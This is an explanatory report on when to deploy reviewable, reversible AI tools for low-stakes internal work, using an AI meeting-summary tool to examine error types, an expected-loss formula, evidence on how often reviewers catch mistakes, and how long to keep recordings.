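# Criteria for deploying reviewable, reversible AI tools in low-stakes internal work

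## What low-stakes internal AI tools are, and the argument for deploying them

Low-stakes internal AI tools are programs that an organisation's staff use for routine work in which a mistake would do little harm, such as tidying a draft, sorting a shared mailbox or writing up a meeting. Organisations adopting AI often begin with these tools, reasoning that staff can see and correct the mistakes and keep the damage small while the organisation learns what the technology is good for.

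Governments give much the same advice. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the use of generative artificial intelligence* says federal institutions should experiment with low-risk uses before they consider higher-risk ones. In New Zealand, business.govt.nz's *Pick the right tool and set it up to suit your business* advises businesses to choose a "safe starter task" that is repetitive or time-consuming, where the result is easy to review and a mistake would have little impact. One of its four examples is summarising meeting notes and action items. *Productive Ways to Use GenAI for Civil Servants* recommends using meeting assistants in internal meetings first and larger ones later.

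### A tool that writes up meetings

Suppose a team switches on a tool at the start of its weekly meeting. The tool records and transcribes the conversation, drafts a summary with a list of action items (who has agreed to do what, and by when), and emails the summary only to the people who attended.

Speech recognition and a language model do most of this work. Speech recognition converts recorded speech into a transcript, ideally with a name against each remark. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a language model as an AI model trained on large amounts of text to perform tasks such as generating, translating or summarising it; here it turns the transcript into the summary. Either stage can introduce errors. The speech recogniser may render "can't" as "can", and the summary will then repeat the mistake. Or the transcript may be right, but the language model may report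 a suggestion as a decision. Many errors are harmless. A material error is one that would change what a reader believes people decided, promised or said on a point that matters.

The UK government has built one such tool, Minute. According to the Cabinet Office's instructions, a user uploads a recording, waits five to fifteen minutes for the transcription, and gets structured minutes with an overview, attendees, discussion points, key decisions, action items and next steps. *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* reports that in early user testing in central government, Minute saved an hour on the minutes of a sixty-minute meeting. The Cabinet Office claims a larger saving, saying that minutes typically take two to four hours by hand and under fifteen minutes with the tool. That comparison is between finished minutes and an unchecked draft, so an hour is the safer figure to plan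 on.

An AI agent is an AI system that can act directly on its environment and on the systems it connects to. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this ability as the important difference between agents and earlier generative AI. The team's tool barely qualifies as an agent, since it can only email a fixed list. If the team also let it book follow-up meetings or assign tasks from the action items, a mistake in the summary could have effects before anyone had read it.

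### Four terms

A use is low-stakes when the worst realistic error would do little harm and would not affect anyone's rights, health, livelihood or legal position. The same product can therefore be low-stakes in one use and high-stakes in another. In research on making AI systems behave as intended, *Low-stakes alignment* uses a related definition, in which stakes are low when no handful of decisions matters much by itself and only the system's average behaviour over a long period does. Operators then have time to collect data and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. This is also the best reason for an organisation to start small, because it can learn from early mistakes without any of them doing much harm.

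Reviewability is the degree to which a person can check an AI output against its source record (the recording, transcript or document it came from) with reasonable effort and knowledge. Someone who attended a meeting and has the transcript open can check a summary properly, but a colleague who was away and has only the summary can judge little more than whether it sounds plausible.

Reversibility is the degree to which the effects of a wrong output or action can be undone, who can undo them, how much money or effort that takes, and how long it remains possible. The effects matter more than the text, which anyone can edit. Even a highly reversible error can do serious harm before it is undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify the actions of AI agents by what the responsible party can restore or compensate. They warn that an action open to compensation can still cause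 serious harm or affect people before the compensation arrives, so they do not use reversibility as a replacement for severity.

Bounded scope means fixed limits on a tool's inputs, readers, actions and purposes. The team might restrict the tool to summarizing the weekly meeting and sending one email to attendees, and rule out using the summaries in staff appraisals.

### The case for starting here

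The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies, has set out the argument in a page or two. The coalition grew out of frustration in San José, California, with vendors who were hesitant to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use. The City of San José's *Government AI Coalition* page dates the first meeting, of about 50 agencies, to November 2023 and the first public templates to March 2024. The city hosts the coalition's *Meeting Assistant AI System*, a sample of the form that an agency might fill in before adopting such a tool. The assistant it describes does what the team's tool does, including emailing the notes to everyone in the meeting.

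The coalition calls this system low risk because its "worst performance would be summarizing the meeting incorrectly and missing crucial information", it does not make decisions, and staff can correct errors and add missing information afterwards. The document is an example for agencies to adapt and contains no findings about any product. It also includes sensible precautions, including a pilot on a small subset of meetings, a comparison with manual notes, and training data with a variety of accents.

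These reasons are fair, but they support the conclusion only if someone notices the error, the correction reaches every reader, and nobody uses the summary for anything else.

Take noticing first. The sample form budgets for two staff, at five hours a week each, to install and maintain the system, and assigns nobody to check individual summaries after the pilot. Attendees may catch mistakes if they read the email closely and remember the meeting well. But part of the benefit that the coalition expects is for people who could not follow fast or quiet speakers, or who need bringing up to speed, and these are the readers least likely to see that something is wrong. The coalition also proposes, as a privacy measure, that agencies store the summaries and not the transcripts. This is a reasonable way to hold less sensitive material, but it removes the source record, and a reader who doubts a summary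 is left with memory. (Elsewhere in the same form the coalition proposes a central database of transcripts. An agency that copies the form will have to choose.)

Correcting the stored summary does not change the copies already emailed. Anyone who acted on the first version needs to be told about the correction, and someone has to know who those people are, including anyone who received the email from an attendee.

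The assumption about other uses is the weakest. The coalition itself counts it as an advantage that participants can find old summaries and pick up where they left off. By then some of them will have forgotten the discussion, and they will use a summary written as a reminder as evidence of what people agreed. This is an example of downstream use, which is any later use of an output beyond the purpose for which the tool produced it. Although the tool makes no decisions, people may rely on its summaries when they make theirs.

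### Expected loss per summary

The argument becomes easier to test as arithmetic. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards institute's framework for managing AI risk, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. For one summary from the meeting tool, the expected loss L is:

L = p × (1 − d) × [r × c_fix + (1 − r) × c_perm]

In the formula, p is the probability that a summary contains a material error. Review catches a share d of such errors before anyone uses the summary, so a share 1 − d gets through. Someone later corrects a share r of those, at a cost of c_fix each. The rest are never corrected, at a cost of c_perm each.

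| Symbol | Meaning for the meeting tool | What acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| p | The chance that a summary contains a material error | The quality of the tool and the recording; bounded scope, if it keeps the tool to meetings it handles well |
| d | The detection rate: the share of material errors that review catches before anyone uses the summary | Reviewability, and whether anyone actually does the checking |
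| r | The share of missed errors that somebody later puts right | Reversibility; also reviewability, since somebody must still find the error |
| c_fix | The cost of putting one right: establishing what people said, telling every reader, redoing work | Reversibility; also bounded scope, since fewer readers means fewer people to tell |
| c_perm | The cost of an error that nobody ever puts right | Bounded scope, through who reads the summary and what they may use it for |

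The part in square brackets can be rewritten as c_fix + (1 − r) × (c_perm − c_fix). Every missed error adds at least the cost of fixing it, and each one that nobody fixes also adds the difference between the two costs. If that difference is small, because the worst outcome is that two colleagues prepare the same slides, r hardly matters. (If c_perm is smaller than c_fix, it is better to leave the error unfixed.) If c_perm is very large, even a small share of unfixed errors can make up most of the sum.

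In these terms, the GovAI Coalition claims that c_perm is small, because the tool makes no decisions, and that r is high, because staff can correct the text. It doesn't estimate d. c_perm also depends on how the text is used, so it can change even if the software doesn't. A sentence that wrongly records that an employee promised a report by Friday causes an awkward conversation within the team, but the same sentence could contribute to the employee losing their job if it were used in a disciplinary hearing.

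The formula is simplified, and some of its gaps make the tool look better than it is. It treats each symbol as a single average, although errors differ. A missing "not" is harder to spot than a garbled name and may do far more damage. If reviewers tend to miss the more damaging errors, a calculation from averages will understate the loss. The formula also leaves out the reviewers' time and the work of correcting errors they catch early.

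It also leaves out the harm that an accurate summary can do. *Your AI notetaker could be your company’s biggest liability* (Angelo, 2026) reports that Arielle Patrick, managing partner of the advisory firm Upland Workshop, has spoken of clients losing legal privilege because an AI notetaker sent round notes. Legal privilege keeps certain confidential communications out of an opponent's hands. This is one adviser's experience and doesn't show how common the problem is, but the mechanism is plausible, and correcting the wording of the notes would not restore the privilege.

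L also omits a point in the tool's favour, because it counts the loss from the tool but not the loss from the alternative, a tired colleague taking notes who also makes errors that nobody catches. NIST notes that managing the risk of a system meant to augment or replace human work requires a baseline for comparison, which is hard to construct. It also warns that deployers may not recognise risks peculiar to their own use, and that laboratory measurements may differ from results in operation. A vendor's accuracy figure is therefore a poor substitute for p, and it does not measure d, r or the two costs, which depend on the organisation.

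### Internal, low-stakes and draft-only

A tool is not low-stakes just because it is internal or only produces drafts, though people often cite these facts as proof.

An internal tool is one whose output stays with the organisation's own staff. Internal work can still have serious consequences. A dismissal file may never leave the personnel department, but someone can lose their livelihood because of a mistake in it. The file feeds a high-consequence decision, meaning one with a serious or lasting effect on a person or organisation. Rules for internal tools may not address this risk because they were written for another purpose. For example, a World Health Organization guidance entry by Pujari (2026), filed under "internal facing", is meant to protect information. It allows staff to transcribe and summarise meeting notes with approved tools and forbids unapproved tools for confidential meetings.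 Taken alone, this rule would let staff use an approved tool for a disciplinary interview as freely as for a planning lunch. An outside audience does not in itself make a use risky either, and New Zealand's safe starter tasks include drafting social media posts.

Whether a use is low-stakes depends on the consequences of the output, so the same tool can be low-stakes in one setting and not in another. In *Building better frontline services*, the British government also presents the tool Minute as an aid for social care assessments and meetings with probation officers, where officials make decisions that can affect someone's life. Similarly, New Zealand treats summarising meeting notes as a starter task, while Canada treats summarising client information as a higher-risk use because the summary can affect how an officer views and decides a case, and through that the client's rights. This reasoning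 applies even if the client summary is as accurate as the meeting summary.

Some internal AI tools only write drafts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades twelve classes of AI action by reversibility and consequence. It rates drafting for a person as fully reversible, writing internal records such as case notes as reversible, and notifying a customer as hard to reverse. The text of a draft is fully reversible because a person can delete it and nothing remains. But a draft has effects once someone adopts it, and a case note is easy to undo only until someone acts on it.

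Some public bodies have staff review AI drafts before they are used. MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) describes a tool from the UK housing ministry that produces a draft transcript and summary for a council officer to review. Its designers want no AI-generated content to reach a case record without that review, so they are basing the safeguard on the record the draft is meant for. West Berkshire Council, which has been trialling Minute for planning committees, similarly stresses that the tool assists staff and does not create the final record. Staff can edit the draft and publish it online once they judge it accurate. In both cases, the protection depends on how well staff check the draft.

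The team's meeting tool emails its summary to everyone before anyone has approved it, and that email is the record of the meeting unless somebody writes a better version.

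## How AI meeting summaries go wrong

The chance of a material error in a summary, p, builds up over several steps: recording the sound, recognising the words, working out who spoke them, choosing what to keep and listing the action items. Each step usually works from the output of the one before, so a language model that receives the word "fifty" cannot check the recording to find that the speaker said "fifteen".

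### From sound to words

Some information is lost before speech recognition starts, because two people talk at once or someone sits too far from the microphone. The recogniser often fills the gap with a plausible word. Suppose Farida tells the team, "The renewal is fifteen thousand, and Anneke needs the form by the ninth," and the summary reads, "Licence renewal will cost £50,000. Form due to Annika by the 9th." The price and the name are both wrong, but neither looks like a mistake.

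Developers usually measure transcription by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It counts all words equally, so missing a "the" raises the rate as much as missing a "not".

Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *OSynth*, looked at which words the errors fall on. They work for Otter.ai, which sells a meeting notetaker. They had language models invent 160 organisations, with staff, projects, emails and slides, and write scripts for 2,126 meetings, which they turned into 570 hours of synthetic speech. Because the meetings are invented, the researchers know who said and promised what. They tested two systems on 238 of the meetings, one built from OpenAI models (with GPT-5.5 writing the summaries) and one from Google's Gemini models.

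Working from audio alone, the OpenAI system had a word error rate of 16.2% and the Gemini system 9.9%. An average meeting in the collection runs to about 2,900 words, so they made roughly 470 and 290 word errors per meeting, most of them probably harmless. But when the researchers sorted the OpenAI system's errors, about two thirds of the faulty passages involved names, numbers and dates, or technical terms. The supplier Sonitec became "Sony Tech" and its SN7142 part lost a digit. A payment message called pacs.008 became "PAX eight". Readers are likely to act on words like these and can seldom guess the right version from context.

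### Who said it

Speaker diarisation divides a recording by voice, and a further step matches names to the voices. Suppose Ruth asks who can take Thursday's supplier call. Owen answers, "I can't, I'm away," and Colin says straight after, "I'll do it, then." If the tool assigns both replies to one voice, the summary may list "Owen to take the supplier call on Thursday."

Porada and colleagues measured how well information about the workplace prevents such mistakes. They gave the system either audio alone or audio plus its own notes on earlier meetings, voice samples from each person, a list of names, and the relevant slides and emails.

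| Measure | OpenAI, audio only | OpenAI, with context | Gemini, audio only | Gemini, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word error rate | 16.2% | 14.4% | 9.9% | 9.5% |
| Numbers and dates recovered | 68.0% | 88.3% | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Technical terms recovered | 68.4% | 77.8% | 80.9% | 84.1% |
| Action items with the right person's name | 48.5% | 69.0% | 6.9% | 63.0% |
| Same person given the same name across meetings | 22.0% | 47.6% | 26.5% | 34.9% |

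Context hardly changes the word error rate, but it strongly affects whether names are right. Gemini's 6.9% on names looks worse than it is, because a system without a list of names can only guess from what people call each other, and the researchers required exact matches from Gemini but gave the OpenAI system credit for partial names. Even with full context, about a third of the action items from either system lacked the right name. For numbers, the choice of system mattered more than context, because Gemini did better from audio alone than the OpenAI system did with full context.

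The kind of context matters too. The OpenAI system called one employee, Devon Ashby, "Bevan" when it had only the audio and "Devin" when it could also read its own notes on earlier meetings. It got his name right only with the staff list and a sample of his voice. Across the whole test, the earlier notes made little difference. In a smaller run on 50 meetings, the system with its earlier notes named the right person for 52% of action items. Adding written material such as member lists and agendas raised this to 75%, adding voice samples alone raised it to 70%, and adding both raised it to 79%. The team's tool emails the attendees, so it should at least have their names.

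The paper is inconsistent about numbers. In the smaller run, written material raised the share of numbers recovered from 64% to 98%, yet in a separate error analysis the researchers conclude that it helps less with numbers because the documents contain few of them. Written material may help with an identifier such as pacs.008, which appears in a project document, but not with a price that somebody mentions once. If so, a staff list or agenda would not have helped the tool recover Farida's figure of fifteen thousand.

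Giving a model context can also introduce errors. When the researchers gave a Gemini model a list of expected vocabulary, it changed words that were already right, until they told it to leave doubtful cases alone. In an open-source system they also tried, a model told to fix only the vocabulary of a poor transcript tended to summarise it instead.

These percentages come from synthetic English speech with unusually even pacing, and Porada and colleagues don't claim that they carry over to natural recordings. When they checked eight real meetings, with the Gemini system only, they found a small improvement in the same direction. The study is good evidence about which errors are most common and which kinds of context help, but a team shouldn't use its percentages as p.

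### What the summary leaves out

A language model selects what to include in a summary and can leave out a condition the reader needs. Suppose Colin proposes moving the launch to March, and Farida replies, "March is fine, but legal hasn't cleared the data transfer, so please don't announce it." The summary reads, "The team agreed to move the launch to March." This is true, but a colleague who missed the meeting may announce the date that afternoon.

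Any short summary has to drop a lot. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (Kirstein, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that extracts separate facts from a transcript, scores each for relevance and keeps about 40% of them. Its summaries run to 250 tokens (somewhat under 200 words) and hold about nine main facts and a dozen supporting ones. Such a system would keep Farida's warning only if a model scored it high enough.

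Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) measured omissions directly in *DIAL-SUMMER*. They had pairs of annotators check 192 summaries for ten kinds of error. The language model Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries from typed chats between a person and an AI assistant. These chats should be easier to summarize than a meeting, because they have only two speakers, at most twenty turns and no speech recognition. Even so, 29.7% of the summaries left out at least one whole turn, most often from the middle of the chat, where one would expect to find objections. When any missing detail counted as an error, 73.4% failed, but a perfectly good summary could fail that test.

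### When a suggestion becomes a decision

Shortening a remark often removes the words that made it tentative. Suppose Ruth says, "We could maybe drop Leeds from the pilot if the numbers stay bad," somebody murmurs "possibly", and the conversation moves on. The summary then lists "Drop Leeds from the pilot" under "Key decisions".

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) sorts 1,049 cases in which three OpenAI models, working as meeting assistants, made statements that the meeting did not support. The largest group, 27.3%, were overconfident paraphrases of ambiguous wording. Another 16.0% credited a remark to the wrong speaker, and 13.4% overstated how final a decision was. These are shares of the failures that the researchers found by searching for them, so they don't measure how many summaries contain one.

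A related error is to report somebody's claim as fact. If Owen says that the supplier has fixed the billing fault, a careful note-taker attributes this to Owen, who may only have heard it from the supplier. If the summary says only that the supplier has fixed the fault, readers can't tell that this was Owen's claim. Ramnath and colleagues call this viewpoint distortion and found it in 20.8% of their summaries. They regard it as acceptable in low-stakes cases but a problem in high-stakes ones, such as a conversation between a bank and its client.

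Developers can overcorrect when they try to stop summaries from reporting decisions nobody made. Kirstein and colleagues instruct their system to filter out hedged remarks such as "Maybe we should...". That should prevent some of these errors, but it could also remove objections, which people often hedge, particularly when they disagree with a manager.

### Invented commitments

Action items combine the earlier errors and add owners and deadlines that nobody agreed to. Suppose Farida says, "Someone should probably look at the onboarding guide," and Owen says, "Mm, yeah." The summary lists "Owen to update the onboarding guide by Friday," although Owen promised nothing and nobody mentioned Friday. A list with fields for the person responsible and the deadline may encourage the model to fill in both.

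In *Evaluation-as-Search*, invented or over-specified action items make up 10.4% of the failures. They account for 15.8% of the failures found in GPT-5.2-chat and 8.3% of those found in the older GPT-4.1, while overstated decisions account for 8.5% and 17.5% respectively. The mix of mistakes could therefore change when a supplier changes the underlying model, and people who have learned to look for one kind may miss the other.

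AI summaries sometimes assign a real commitment to an invented person. In one of the *OSynth* meetings, Darren promised to deliver the "Arc enclosure stack-up" by Friday. Working from audio alone, the OpenAI system called the task "the odd enclosure power stack-up" and assigned it to Ryan, although there was no Ryan in the meeting. Its instructions allowed it to write "Unassigned".

### Why published error rates disagree

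Anyone looking for a ready-made value of p will find very different figures, partly because researchers count different things.

Ramnath and colleagues report that 70.3% of their summaries contained at least one hallucination, a term they use for most kinds of wrong or unsupported content. The summaries averaged about four sentences, and most types of error, when present, affected only one of them, so a count by sentence would have produced a much lower figure.

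The share of summaries with an error can be much higher than the share of action items with one. In *OSynth*, the OpenAI system with full context failed to give the right name for 31% of action items. Suppose each summary lists three items. If the errors were independent, 67% of summaries would contain at least one wrong name (1 − 0.69³). If they always occurred together, so that a summary got all three names right or all three wrong, the figure would be 31%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, since a tool that gets a name wrong tends to do so throughout the meeting. In one meeting, the audio-only version got Devon's name wrong on all six of his tasks.

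Studies also treat omissions and inventions differently. *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline* (2026) compares summaries with a reference list of points for each meeting. It counts 5,619 claims that the list does not support, 3,224 fabricated facts and 2,200 missing points. By these counts, inventions are four times as common as omissions, but the ratio depends on how complete the list is. If the list is incomplete, a true remark can count as unsupported, and there are fewer points for a summary to miss. The same study counts only 131 changes of certainty, although overconfident wording is the largest category in *Evaluation-as-Search*. Perhaps evaluators working from a list count overstated decisions as unsupported claims. *Evaluation-as-Search* has no category for omissions, so a tool could leave out every objection without adding to that study's total.

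Counting errors also gives a misspelt surname the same weight as an invented dismissal. Kirstein and colleagues instead rate eight kinds of error by their effect on the summary, with 5 as the worst score, which is closer to measuring material errors. They tested summaries of 50 meetings from each of two collections. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had median scores of 3 or 4 for hallucination and for omission, but only 1 or 2 for faults of language, so the summaries read well even where the content was poor. The researchers' own system, which checks extracted facts before it writes, reduced the scores for both hallucination and omission to 1. However, GPT-4o gave the ratings as well as writing some of the summaries, and newer models have since replaced both models tested.

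Even careful human annotation may not settle such questions, because people disagree about what counts as an error. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) spent almost £800 to have 124 crowd workers mark errors in 496 short AI-written hotel descriptions, with two workers checking each. On a scale from 0 (no marks in common) to 1 (identical marks), agreement was between 0.11 and 0.20 when both workers had to mark the same place and name the same type of error, and at most 0.34 when their marks only had to overlap. Only 24% of the workers passed simple attention checks.

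Experts at the hotel company then examined 60 of the marks and found that 32 were not errors. Of the other 28, they judged 13 to have a low business impact, 13 medium and 2 high. The number of errors in that sample is therefore 60, 28, 15 or 2, depending on what counts as an error. False alarms were more common with longer source texts, apparently because workers marked a statement as wrong when they couldn't find it quickly. Meeting transcripts are much longer than hotel descriptions, so this problem could well be worse for meeting summaries.

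Many evaluations of meeting summaries now rely on software because it is cheaper than people. *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025) reports on a research competition in writing minutes, whose organisers used only automatic scoring because they couldn't afford human evaluation. They scored entries on adequacy (covering the main topics), fluency, grammar and relevance, none of which directly measures whether the minutes are true. In *OSynth*, the researchers told the model that scored faithfulness to ignore who said what, because they measured that separately. A summary that attributes Colin's promise to Owen could therefore still get full marks for faithfulness. Buyers should ask what a vendor's faithfulness score leaves out.

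None of these meeting studies counts the errors in summaries that a workplace tool sent to real attendees. The closest equivalent is from medicine. *One note in three* (2026) reports verified failures in 31.3% of 565 notes from three AI products in clinical use. A panel reviewed the suspected errors and rejected about nine in ten, so the figure would have been higher if the panel had accepted more of them.

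### Whose words the tool gets wrong

An average error rate also hides differences between speakers. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and colleagues found that OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of audio segments, and did so more often for people with aphasia, a language disorder that can make speech slow and halting. They tested the 2023 version of the service, and the systems in *OSynth* use newer models, so the 1% figure is out of date. Differences between speakers are still worth checking for, because a newer model can make fewer errors on average and still make more for some speakers than for others.

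*OSynth* cannot show whether the gap has closed. Its test meetings are all in English, its researchers matched voices to characters by gender, not accent, and it does not compare speakers with and without speech impairments. The varied training data the GovAI Coalition asks for may help, but only results broken down by speaker would show whether it had.

An average error rate can hide a much higher rate for one person. Suppose a tool distorts 2% of the important remarks made by seven members of a team and 10% of those made by the eighth, who has a strong regional accent. If all eight speak equally often, the average is 3%, but the tool distorts the eighth person's promises and objections five times as often as anyone else's. In a planning meeting, this is an irritation to her. If her manager later reads through the summaries to see who contributes and who delivers, it puts her at a disadvantage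 unrelated to her work.

### Compared with a human note-taker

There is little direct evidence on how errors in AI meeting summaries compare with those in a colleague's notes. The closest comparisons come from other kinds of text.

In early 2024 the Australian securities regulator tested Llama 2 on submissions to a parliamentary inquiry, and assessors scored staff-written summaries far above the model's. Llama 2 is now several generations old. *TN-Eval* (2025) gives a more mixed result for therapy notes. Experts who did not know each note's source preferred the AI notes to the therapists' own on every measure except detailed faithfulness to the session. The therapists' notes were shorter and covered some of the expected points less well. The difference in length was greatest in the section on next steps, where therapists averaged 29 words and the AI 78.5, because the AI added material such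 as short-term and long-term goals.

That section is the part of a therapy note most like a list of action items. If the same pattern holds in meetings, replacing a human note-taker with the tool would mean fewer gaps but more statements that nobody made. This could be a good exchange for a team that mainly wants reminders. It is a poor one where people treat the list as a record of who promised what, because a missing action item may lead someone to ask about it, while an invented one comes with a name and a date and gives nobody a reason to ask.

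A human note-taker can stop the meeting to ask, "Colin, are you taking that?" The team's tool only records and drafts, so it has to either guess what an unclear exchange meant or leave it out.

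## Reviewability: whether an output can be checked, and whether people check it

The meeting tool's summaries will sometimes contain errors or omissions. The harm these cause depends heavily on the detection rate, d. This rate can be low because reviewers have nothing to check the summary against, or because they don't check it even when they have what they need.

### What makes a summary checkable

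To check a summary, a reader needs a source record that still exists, a quick way to find the part of the record that each statement is based on, and enough knowledge of the meeting to notice what is missing. Checking must also take much less time than writing the minutes from scratch, or people will stop doing it.

The recording is the best source record, because the other records derive from it. If the speech recogniser wrote "fifty thousand" when Farida said "fifteen thousand", the summary will repeat the error, and a reader who checks it against the transcript will find nothing wrong. A colleague's notes are an even weaker check. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 reference notes by clinicians against transcripts of the consultations. They found at least one material discrepancy in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in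 one collection and 7.1 in the other. Not all of these are mistakes, since many were missing facts, which a clinician may leave out on purpose. Even so, when an agency compares AI summaries with manual notes, as the GovAI Coalition suggests for its pilot, some of the disagreements will be the note-taker's fault.

Linking each statement in a summary to the relevant moment in the recording lets readers check it without searching. Somebody who doubts "Owen to take the supplier call" can listen to ten seconds and hear that it was Colin who volunteered. But the links have to be right, and a language model can invent a reference as easily as a fact. Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)*, had a model check a table of extracts from research documents. It approved three of the four passages that the researchers had inserted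 at random, and for two of those three it cited the pages they supposedly came from. A reader who opens the cited page will see the problem at once, but if nobody opens it, the reference makes the summary look better supported than it is.

Time is a harder constraint. At the pace of the meetings in *OSynth*, an hour-long meeting produces a transcript of nearly 11,000 words, which takes about 45 minutes to read. Minute saved its early users an hour on a meeting of that length, so reading the whole transcript would take up most of the time saved. If the summary makes a dozen statements and each has a working link, a reader can check them all in perhaps ten minutes.

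Evidence is mixed on whether AI drafts save doctors time when they reply to patients. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports on an analysis of 146,000 conversations, which found that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would spend writing the replies themselves. Researchers at NYU found a saving of about 20 seconds a reply, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts. In the real-world pilots among them, clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. Staff may therefore report larger time savings than an organisation would find by timing their work.

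People also tend to check less when checking is laborious. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer to an AI output when it is harder to corroborate. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is mainly about AI systems that audit software, summarises research showing that explanations can make people rely too much on an output, but reduce overreliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone.

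A more capable model's work is not necessarily easier to check. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a narrow coding agent whose work comes with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a stronger general model clicking through someone's account. By the same reasoning, a team may be better off with a plainer summary that links to the recording than with a better-written one that doesn't.

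### Why an absent reader misses what is missing

A meeting summary might say, "The team agreed to move the launch to March," but leave out Farida's warning that legal hasn't cleared the data transfer. If Ruth attended the meeting and reads the summary that afternoon, she may well remember that someone raised a problem, and she can find out what it was from the transcript.

Her manager was on leave. Everything in the sentence is true, so nothing prompts the manager to doubt it. If she follows the link, she will hear Colin propose March and Farida reply, "March is fine." If the clip stops there, checking will make her more confident.

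Memory is only a partial substitute for the recording when people check a meeting summary. It fades within days, and people remember their own promises better than other people's. Owen is the best person to check "Owen to update the onboarding guide by Friday", so it makes sense for everyone to confirm the items under their own name. But these checks do little to catch promises the summary leaves out.

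A false statement gives the reader something to look up, but to find an omission, a reader who wasn't there has to go through the whole transcript. Links that cut the time for checking statements to ten minutes therefore don't shorten the search for omissions, which still takes 45 minutes. A suspected omission is also harder to confirm, because someone has to establish that the missing remark belonged in the summary. *One note in three* collected 1,284 possible omissions from AI-written medical notes, and its panel upheld only 6.1% of them, compared with 24.6% of the suspected fabrications.

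There is some evidence against this. Fox and colleagues report that in a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI output caught omissions about as often as false statements. But a doctor reading a drafted reply to a patient knows roughly what a good reply contains, while someone reading the summary of a planning meeting they missed doesn't know what it should contain. Omissions are therefore probably hardest to catch for readers who missed the meeting, though no experiment has compared them with attendees on meeting summaries.

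### Records of the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, use "reviewability" more broadly to mean having the technical and organisational records needed to examine an entire process. Comparing one summary with its recording won't explain why the tool keeps distorting what the same colleague says, or who decided that nobody needed to check. The paper draws on English administrative law, under which a court reviewing a public body mostly asks whether it reached its decision properly, and seldom whether the decision was right.

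Cobbe and colleagues' framework covers commissioning a system, building the model, using it to make decisions, and investigating it afterwards. At each stage, the organisation works out who may have to answer to whom and keeps the records those people would need. The framework is concerned with decisions about people, which the meeting tool does not make. But it includes systems that only supply information a person later uses to make a decision, and people can easily come to use a meeting summary this way.

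For the team, a modest version would record why the team adopted the tool and for which meetings. For each summary, it would also record the model version, the AI draft and the final text, who checked it, who received it, and any later correction. The model version matters because a different model may make different mistakes.

Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what happens, because practice tends to drift from written procedure. If the procedure requires Ruth to check every summary against the transcript, but the log shows that she opened the transcript twice in six months, the log is much better evidence about d than the procedure is.

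They also warn against keeping everything. Large stores of records are expensive, and reviewers may be unable to find what matters in them. Records should be accurate, proportionate, comprehensible and relevant to the people who will use them. Records can also expose the people they describe, a particular problem with recordings of colleagues talking.

### Keeping or deleting the recording

There are good reasons to delete meeting recordings. A recording contains much that a summary rightly omits, such as somebody's reason for taking sick leave or an unkind remark about a client, and a leak would expose everyone present. Even without a leak, a searchable archive of everything each employee has said is likely to be used in ways nobody agreed to, and people who know about it may stop raising doubts.

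But a participant whom deletion protects may also need the recording. If the summary wrongly says that Owen promised to update the guide by Friday, the recording is his best evidence that he made no such promise. Under the San José template the recording would be deleted, and he could dispute the summary only from memory.

| What the team keeps | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Recording and transcript, indefinitely | Anyone can settle a dispute at any time, including one about misheard words | Most exposure if it leaks; most tempting for other uses; may inhibit discussion |
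| Transcript only | Easy to search; no voices on file | Cannot reveal the recogniser's own errors; still contains the sensitive remarks |
| Summary only | Least sensitive material | Nobody can check it except from memory |
| Recording and transcript for a fixed period | Allows checking while people still remember the meeting | No help with disputes that start later |
| Short clips behind decisions and action items | Supports the statements most likely to matter | The clips inherit the summary's omissions; someone must choose where each one starts and stops |

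For routine meetings, the best compromise is usually to keep the recording and transcript for a fixed period, such as a month. This gives everyone time to object and lets somebody returning from leave check what they missed. The team should pause the deletion if a dispute begins in the meantime. People may still rely on a summary years later, when nobody can check it against the recording or transcript. An organisation that expects to use summaries that way has to keep the source or accept that the summary proves very little.

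The team can restrict access to the records however long it keeps them. Cobbe and colleagues recommend access controls, encryption and a log of who has opened the records. The team might let attendees replay the parts of the meeting that the summary cites and require a reason for opening anything else. Some organisations will have less choice about how long to keep records, because the law requires them to keep certain records or to delete personal data they no longer need.

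### How many errors reviewers catch

People miss many errors even with the source to hand. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average physician missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, so d in the formula was about one third. Each flawed draft got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician dealt with all four.

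epocrates, a medical reference service, adds that physicians sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without editing them at all. Since they missed about two thirds, they must have edited many of the others and left the error in. An organisation that counts edited summaries as checked summaries will therefore overestimate d. The physicians themselves were content. Nine in ten agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, although more than a fifth of the drafts they had just read were faulty.

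The experiment was small and simulated, and the physicians all came from a single hospital system. It does not establish why they missed the errors. They may have trusted the AI too much or read quickly, as people do with a colleague's draft.

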